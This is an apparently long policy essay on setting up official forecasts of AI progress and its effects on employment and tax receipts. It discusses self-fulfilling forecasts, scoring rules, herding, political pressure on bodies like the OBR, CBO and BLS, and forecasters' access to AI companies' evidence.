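*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a game theory paper, cites several works on how peace and conflict can both arise as self-fulfilling prophecies. This makes it plausible that a published technology forecast could also be self-fulfilling, but it isn't evidence that this happens. Nobody has been able to observe how rivals respond to official capability forecasts because there have been none to study.

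An official forecast would probably have little effect on the leading AI companies, because their executives already predict very fast progress and can see their unreleased models. Most forecasters have underestimated AI, so an official forecast might even be for slower progress than the companies expect. The forecast could have more effect on a government with little expertise of its own, or on legislators deciding how much to spend on catching up with a rival country.

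A forecast encourages a race if it stresses the advantage of being first, but it can discourage one by stressing shared dangers. If it persuaded both companies that releasing untested models would probably cause expensive accidents, going ahead might be worth only 4 points, and each company would wait if it thought the other was more than 40% likely to wait.

The argument that forecasts could encourage a race is a weak objection to forecasts of bookkeeping jobs, which give companies or states little to race for. It is a stronger objection to a forecast of when AI will give one country a military advantage. *Save 2050* recommends conditional wording, such as what will happen "if no action is taken", and several scenarios side by side. This would at least remind readers that they can still change the outcome.

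### Why a heeded warning looks like an error

People sometimes predict an outcome in order to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a medical condition early enough to prevent it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a forecast of a disease's spread can lead to drastic public health measures and then appear wrong.

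The same could happen with jobs. An official forecaster predicts that an occupation with 100,000 workers will shrink to between 55,000 and 70,000 in four years. The accompanying trend forecast is 95,000 to 105,000. Alarmed legislators subsidise retraining within firms, and employment falls only to 90,000. The official forecast gets an interval score of 115 and the trend forecast gets 35, where lower is better. If the warning saved 25,000 jobs, it was very valuable, yet it scores much worse than a forecast that would have prompted nobody to act.

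The PREPARE Act has no clear remedy for this problem. The Secretary of Labor could adjust scores only for shocks unrelated to AI's economic effects, and a government's response to an AI forecast would be unlikely to count. The bill also calls for a "holistic forecast", so the forecaster would presumably have to include the likely reaction to the forecast itself. If she expected legislators to act, she would have to predict milder effects, which might persuade legislators that they didn't need to act.

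Scoring rules, which are meant to keep forecasters honest, also work less well when forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a forecaster can predict well either by *learning* more about the world or by *steering* it towards something easier to predict.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a simple model of steering in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the published one. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that an occupation will shrink, and that publication moves the chance halfway towards her forecast. If she honestly says 60%, her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she exaggerates and says 100%, the chance rises to 80% and her expected score improves to 0.20. If publication moves the chance only a fifth of the way, her best answer is about 63%. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore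 small unless people follow the forecast closely.

Conditional forecasts would help a little. In the retraining example, the forecaster might predict 55,000 to 70,000 jobs without new subsidies and 80,000 to 95,000 with them. Scorers could then check the second range against the 90,000 jobs that remained, but they could never check the first, so they still wouldn't know how many jobs the subsidies had saved. A forecaster who had been too gloomy could also claim that people had heeded her warning. Before accepting that excuse, an evaluator should at least ask who acted on the forecast, when, and whether their actions were large enough to explain the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

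The department could learn more by making forecasts for 30 occupations, publishing a randomly chosen 15 and sealing the rest until the outcomes are known. The sealed forecasts would show how well the forecaster predicts when nobody can react to her forecasts, and comparing the two groups would give a rough idea of how much publication changes the outcome. Thirty occupations might be too few to detect a small effect, and people in the sealed group would go without a forecast that might have helped them.

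## Pressures on official forecasters

Official forecasters can publish forecasts that differ from what they expect, either to satisfy ministers who want a more optimistic figure or to protect their own reputations. When they forecast AI, they may also never see the best evidence, because private companies hold it.

### Optimistic governments

Governments that forecast their own budgets tend to be too optimistic. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) found that official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, especially during booms and when they looked three years ahead. A chart of Frankel's results in de Rugy's *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts* shows an average error in the budget balance of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In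 Britain, 1.5% of GDP is more than £40 billion, while the OBR's October 2026 forecast had the government meeting its main fiscal rule by only £15 billion.

Some of this optimism was probably honest, since the data extend to the financial crisis and its aftermath, which private forecasters mostly failed to predict too. But honest mistakes don't easily explain what happened in the eurozone, where governments had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's paper, the agreement made the optimism worse. Every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries forecast that their deficits would soon be below 3%, even when they were above it at the time.

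Suppose a finance minister expects a deficit of 3.5% of GDP and wants to forecast 3% instead. She could cut spending by 0.5% of GDP, which would anger many people. Or, if each extra point of growth reduces the deficit by half a point, she could add one point to the growth forecast. AI would be a convenient justification, since nobody could show for several years that she was wrong.

One way to protect forecasts from political pressure is to have independent experts make them. In Chile, panels of these experts have estimated the long-run trends behind the budget since the early 2000s. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts had not been too optimistic, even in booms, and that the country ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007 and could afford to spend more in the recession that followed. But Chile is only one country, and high copper prices made those surpluses easier to run.

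### The British experiment

Britain ended ministers' control of the official forecast in 2010, when the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) replaced the Treasury as forecaster. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, told the Treasury Committee that its forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's for the first three years ahead. They were less accurate in years four and five.

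Hughes partly blamed harder conditions for the OBR's results in later years. When he worked at the Treasury in the 2000s, steady growth was easy to forecast, whereas the OBR has had to forecast through a pandemic and an energy crisis. That is a fair defence, but it means that comparing Treasury and OBR forecasts can't show precisely how much independence helped. In recent years, all of the OBR's error in forecasting borrowing four and five years ahead came from departments spending more than the government had planned.

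Sir Robert Chote, the first permanent chair of the OBR, didn't expect it to forecast the economy better than anyone else, because all forecasters use much the same public data. He thought the Treasury's forecasts had been optimistic in less visible places, such as corporation tax from banks. If that is right, independence matters most in the parts of a forecast that few outsiders can check. An AI forecast would have many such parts, including how many years an insurance company takes to trust software with its claims.

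Even an independent forecaster may have to publish a forecast it doesn't believe. Official British policy is to raise fuel duty with inflation every year, but governments don't do it. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) still has to include the increase in its central forecast, although it also shows what happens without it. In the past few years, the OBR has gained the right to forecast departmental spending that differs from the government's plans. An official AI forecaster would need a similar right, for example to assume that a promised retraining scheme will open late.

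The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, told the Treasury Committee that independent fiscal institutions lower government borrowing costs by the equivalent of £37–55 billion a year for Britain. British government debt is about as large as the economy, so this implies an interest rate 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points lower. That looks high. Governments that set up such institutions may already be more careful with money, so lenders might have charged them less anyway.

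### Ways to lean on a forecaster

On 1 August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A few hours earlier, the agency had reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. The commissioner doesn't calculate the estimates, which BLS revises every month as more employers answer its survey.

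Those figures described jobs that already existed. Forecasts involve much more judgment, so a president can more easily call them biased. If a commissioner expected AI to eliminate a million office jobs and the president had promised the opposite, the commissioner would have good reason to fear being fired, as McEntarfer was, for publishing the forecast.

BLS could also face pressure over both the employment forecasts and the figures used to score them, because it would probably make the forecasts under the AI Workforce PREPARE Act and already publishes the figures. Outsiders would have some protection against tampering, because states hold their own payroll records from unemployment insurance.

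Other official forecasters are harder to fire. Britain's finance minister, the chancellor, needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss any of the three people who lead the OBR, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The US president cannot remove the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), who answers to Congress. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director, told the Treasury Committee that the office established its independence in the 1970s by publishing a very negative review of a Democratic president's proposals, which surprised the Democrats in Congress who had appointed its first director.

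A government can also weaken an official forecaster by cutting its budget. Laura van Geest, who used to run the Dutch government's forecasting bureau, told the same hearing that this was a bigger risk than dismissal because fewer people notice. A body without enough staff does worse work, loses its reputation and ends up with no influence. The Treasury sets the OBR's budget, and MPs could do no more than complain if it cut that budget. Hughes and Chote both said they had always had enough money.

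Leaving a job empty has a similar effect. Hughes resigned after the OBR accidentally released its November 2025 forecast before the chancellor's Budget speech. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, Jonathan Haskel, whom MPs approved in July 2026. Nobody has shown that the delay was deliberate. The OBR's two remaining leaders produced the March forecast without a chair.

Ministers have sometimes tried to change the text of official forecasts. The government may point out factual errors in an OBR forecast before publication, but Civil Service World's *Treasury criticised by MPs* reports that in 2014 the minister Danny Alexander sought changes beyond factual corrections. The Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016) called this an apparent misjudgement that gave the appearance of leaning on the OBR, but said it seemed to have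 done little or no damage.

### One-sided evidence

The most effective pressure may be hard to recognise, such as giving forecasters one-sided evidence. Before each Budget, the Treasury gives the OBR papers on how its new policies might help the economy. Chote said that in ten years he never received a paper saying that an old policy was working less well than expected.

A ministry can mislead an honest forecaster by choosing which evidence to send her. Suppose it has ten genuine studies of its policies, of which five would each raise the forecast of tax receipts by £1 billion and five would each lower it by £1 billion. If the ministry sends only the first five and the forecaster takes them at face value, her forecast will be £5 billion too high.

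The OBR found one partial solution. After it began publishing its estimates of how policies affect growth, departments sent it many small proposals. It counted 19 that might have some effect, then decided to include only those that would change GDP by at least 0.1% after five years, which left six. The threshold saved a lot of work, but it doesn't stop a ministry from hiding bad news about a large policy.

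Official forecasters would face pressure from companies as well as ministers. A company seeking investors would readily send them evidence that its models can replace bookkeepers. If legislators were considering a tax on automation, the same company might prefer to send evidence that bookkeepers still have plenty to do. Forecasters should ask companies for all their results, including the failures.

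### The 2025 productivity forecast

The row over the OBR's 2025 productivity forecast was more about leaks than about the decision to lower it, which the OBR had made early in the process. In the weeks before the November Budget, newspapers reported that the OBR kept changing its mind, that it had found extra money for the chancellor at the last minute, and that it had chosen a convenient period for measuring interest rates.

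Hughes told the Treasury Committee that none of this was true. The OBR had made its main judgments at the start, and had chosen the interest-rate period in the summer, before anyone could know whether it would help. Higher expected earnings had also offset much of the damage from lower productivity. David Miles, another of the OBR's leaders, told a Lords Economic Affairs Committee hearing, *The UK’s fiscal framework* (2025), that the perception of pressure over interest rates was wrong.

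The public evidence therefore shows that people could misrepresent the forecast while the OBR had to keep it secret, but not that the Treasury changed it. After the Budget, the OBR published the history of its estimates, with the Treasury's agreement, to remove what Hughes called a "damaging impression" of its integrity, according to City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves’ fiscal rules*. Chancellor Rachel Reeves had also cited the productivity downgrade as a reason for raising taxes, so the OBR got some of the blame for the tax rises.

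The Dutch bureau dealt with leaks by telling ministers that it would immediately publish any number they leaked. Leaks of its preliminary budget forecast continued, so van Geest decided to publish that forecast every August. An official AI forecaster could also publish on a date fixed long in advance and give ministers the numbers only shortly before everyone else.

### Who elected the forecaster?

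Some critics think official forecasters have too much power. Louise Haigh, a Labour politician and former transport secretary, called the OBR an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition", a remark that MPs read to a Treasury minister at the Treasury Committee. City AM's *Made to be broken?* reports that she also complained that five-year forecasts undervalue public investment, which often takes longer to pay off.

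Lydia Prieg, an economist at the New Economics Foundation, told the Treasury Committee that the OBR has to make value judgments even when it takes a middle estimate from the research, because economists disagree about questions such as how much public investment raises growth. The political economist Ben Clift added that many of the main assumptions depend on the instincts of one or two people. Prieg would have the government produce the forecast again and a larger committee examine it. Members could disagree in public, as they can on Germany's equivalent council, and a chancellor could go ahead with a policy that some of them supported.

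Elmendorf replies that forecasters don't make the decisions. When people told him that nobody had elected him, he agreed, and said this was why CBO never recommends policies. The OBR doesn't either. Chote pointed out that 18 of the world's roughly 55 fiscal councils produce forecasts, and that the government is bound by them in only two countries, neither of which is Britain. The Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* also calls it misguided to describe the OBR as policing the government, which is free to disagree with it.

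The MPs' inquiry reached the same conclusion in September 2026. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), the Treasury Committee rejects any fundamental change to the OBR's position and blames chancellors for leaving themselves such small margins. But it accepts part of Haigh's complaint and recommends an additional ten-year forecast that wouldn't count towards the fiscal rules.

The reply is correct about the law but less convincing about politics. John Glen, a Conservative MP and former Treasury minister, suggested that a chancellor would find it practically impossible to defend openly disagreeing with the OBR. Miles said it would be excellent if chancellors disagreed openly more often. In his view, they could say that the OBR was too pessimistic about a policy, go ahead with it, and see who was right.

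Still, Prieg's solution would give the forecast back to people with a strong reason to be optimistic. Keeping the forecast independent and showing where its forecasters disagree would probably be better. The Resolution Foundation's chief executive, Ruth Curtice, suggested increasing the OBR's leadership from three people to five. An AI forecasting office could go further and publish each member's range beside the official one, since experts disagree about AI even more than about public investment.

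Outside forecasts also help settle disputes over official ones. In 2025, CBO estimated that a large tax and spending bill would have a very small effect on growth, while the administration expected a huge one. Elmendorf said that at least three independent organisations made estimates close to CBO's, and that the administration persuaded few people. An official forecaster of AI and jobs would be much easier to dismiss as biased if no outside groups published similar forecasts.

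### Why forecasters stay close to the crowd

Forecasters may adjust their forecasts to look clever even when nobody threatens them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* how this happens when people judge forecasters' talent by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes.

Suppose everyone expects an occupation to employ 100,000 people in four years, but a forecaster's own research points to 80,000. She trusts both figures equally, so her honest forecast is 90,000. If readers know her method and assume she is honest, they can work out that her research pointed to 80,000. They will think her talented if the outcome is close to 80,000.

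But she expects the outcome to be 90,000, so she would like readers to believe that her research pointed to 90,000. To make them believe it, she has to publish 95,000. Economists call this move towards the crowd *herding*. Once readers expect it, her forecast gives them only a rough idea of what she found.

Contests can push forecasters the other way. Suppose ten people compete for a prize that will be split among everyone with the right answer. There is a 60% chance that employment in an occupation will hardly change and a 25% chance that it will fall sharply. If nine entrants predict little change and the tenth joins them, she has a 60% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, which is worth 6% of it on average. If she predicts a sharp fall, she has a 25% chance of winning the whole prize. She can therefore expect to win more by predicting the fall, even though she thinks little change is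 more likely.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but they can still have reason to exaggerate if they care about their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed this in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 70% chance that an occupation will shrink, and whoever gets the better Brier score wins a prize. If one says 70%, the other can say 71% and win whenever the occupation shrinks. The first should then say 72%, and so on, until both say 100%.

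Each forecaster's expected Brier score has worsened from 0.21 to 0.30 (lower is better). A forecaster who only wants a good score still does best by reporting honestly, but these two want to beat each other. The prize competition in the PREPARE Act could avoid this problem by paying entrants according to their own scores instead of their rank.

### What this means for a single forecaster

An official forecaster with no rivals may still have to compete with a benchmark forecast. Suppose a simple trend gives a 10% chance that an occupation will lose a fifth of its jobs, and the forecaster thinks the chance is 20%. By her own estimate, saying 20% gives her an 80% chance of a worse Brier score than the trend, because the loss probably won't happen, while saying 9% gives her an 80% chance of a better one.

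If the forecaster said 9%, she could expect an average score of 0.172, compared with 0.170 for the trend and 0.160 if she were honest (lower is better). But if newspapers or her boss counted only how often she beat the trend, she would look much better by hiding a risk she believed in. An evaluation should therefore report the difference in average scores, and never the number of occupations in which the official forecast beat the trend.

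Herding is a more likely problem for a single official forecaster, because her reputation depends heavily on a few famous forecasts. If everyone misses an AI boom, she can say that nobody saw it coming, but if she alone predicts one that doesn't arrive, she may have to explain herself to legislators. A new AI forecasting office might instead favor dramatic forecasts for a while, since they attract attention and money.

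The OBR's record could reflect either herding or honest forecasting. Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, told the Treasury Committee that the OBR's economic forecasts had mostly been close to the average forecast, and Chote said that the recent cut to its productivity forecast brought it closer to other forecasters. Moving towards other people's forecasts is often sensible because they contain useful information. Miles also said that an official body has a reason to wait for more evidence before changing its forecasts, because its changes, unlike a bank's, affect the budget.

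Readers could tell the difference more easily if a forecaster published her reasoning in stages. In the example, she would publish the 80,000 from her research, the 100,000 that others expected, and the weight she gave each. If her research was closer to the actual figure year after year, everyone could see that she should give it more weight.

### Evidence that companies hold

The OBR's great advantage over outside forecasters is its access to government information. By law, it can see whatever it reasonably needs and require officials to explain it. When Chote ran it, the equivalent of about 125 full-time officials in the tax, welfare and other departments supplied material for each forecast. Tom Josephs, one of its current leaders, told the Treasury Committee that fiscal councils which only comment on their government's forecast complain most about not getting information.

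Most of the best evidence on AI is outside government. AI companies know how well their unreleased models perform, which tasks customers use their released models for, and how much faster their own engineers work with AI. An official forecaster without this evidence could be months behind on what AI can do.

METR relied on Anthropic's internal records for its November 2026 estimate of how much faster the company was improving its models. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an outsider with access was able to correct the company's account.

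Anthropic's reason for the redactions isn't obviously bad, especially if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. But readers have to take METR's word for much of its argument. METR also depends on Anthropic's permission, so Anthropic could offer less access next time if it disliked the conclusions.

A government could give an official forecaster the legal right to see confidential data and punish her staff for leaking it, as governments do with tax records. She would publish only the forecast and general reasons for it. Public scores are especially useful when much of the evidence has to stay secret, because outsiders who can't check the evidence can still score the forecasts and learn over a few years how far to trust them.

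Giving the government access to AI models doesn't automatically help the public. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to let the government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A forecaster inside the administration might therefore see the test results but be unable to publish anything based on them, and one outside it might not see them at all.

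### Where to put the forecaster

No existing body has all the independence, expertise and access it would need.

| Possible home | Independence | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics agency, such as BLS | Weak if the president can fire its head | Jobs and wages, but not AI testing | Confidential data from employers |
| Fiscal institution, such as the OBR or CBO | Stronger, because legislators help protect it | Growth, taxes and spending | Government data, but no special right to AI companies' records |
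| AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Weak if it is part of a ministry | Testing AI systems, but not forecasting jobs | Some models before release, if companies agree |
| Outside panel | Strong if members have fixed terms and no stake in AI companies | Whatever mixture the government appoints | None, unless a law provides it |

An AI institute seems the natural choice to forecast capabilities because it already tests the systems. It could forecast results on its own tests and soon find out whether it was right. But it might be reluctant to publish a forecast that embarrassed a ministry promoting AI or a company whose cooperation it needed.

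The institute would be a poor choice for forecasting jobs or tax receipts. Fiscal institutions and statistics agencies already have the data and understand how slowly firms change. Fiscal institutions are better protected from ministers, but BLS knows far more about individual occupations. If Congress gives the job to BLS, as the PREPARE Act allows, it should first make the commissioner harder to fire.

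An outside panel is probably most useful for checking the others. It could choose the benchmark forecasts, calculate the scores and decide whether a recession justified adjusting them, which the PREPARE Act would leave to the Secretary of Labor. Finding members might be difficult, because many leading AI experts work for AI companies or own shares in them. The government could let these experts advise the panel without giving them a vote.

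In Britain, the AI Security Institute could forecast capabilities, and the OBR could use that forecast to estimate AI's effect on growth and tax. Britain could do this without much new law, because the OBR's right to government information would presumably cover the institute's test results if the OBR needed them for a budget forecast.

This would be harder in the United States. The administration controls the tests of new models, but CBO works for Congress. Elmendorf said that CBO's analysts talk regularly to their counterparts in government departments, but he kept those conversations between technical staff and never spoke to the president's budget director. That arrangement works for tax data that both sides are used to sharing, but it would be much less reliable for secret AI tests. Congress would probably have to give CBO a specific right to see them.

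Dividing the work makes it easier for each body to blame another. If the OBR overestimated tax receipts in 2031, it could say the institute had been wrong about AI, and the institute could say firms had adopted AI more slowly than the OBR assumed. Each body should therefore publish its part of the forecast separately, and the panel should score each part that has an observable outcome.
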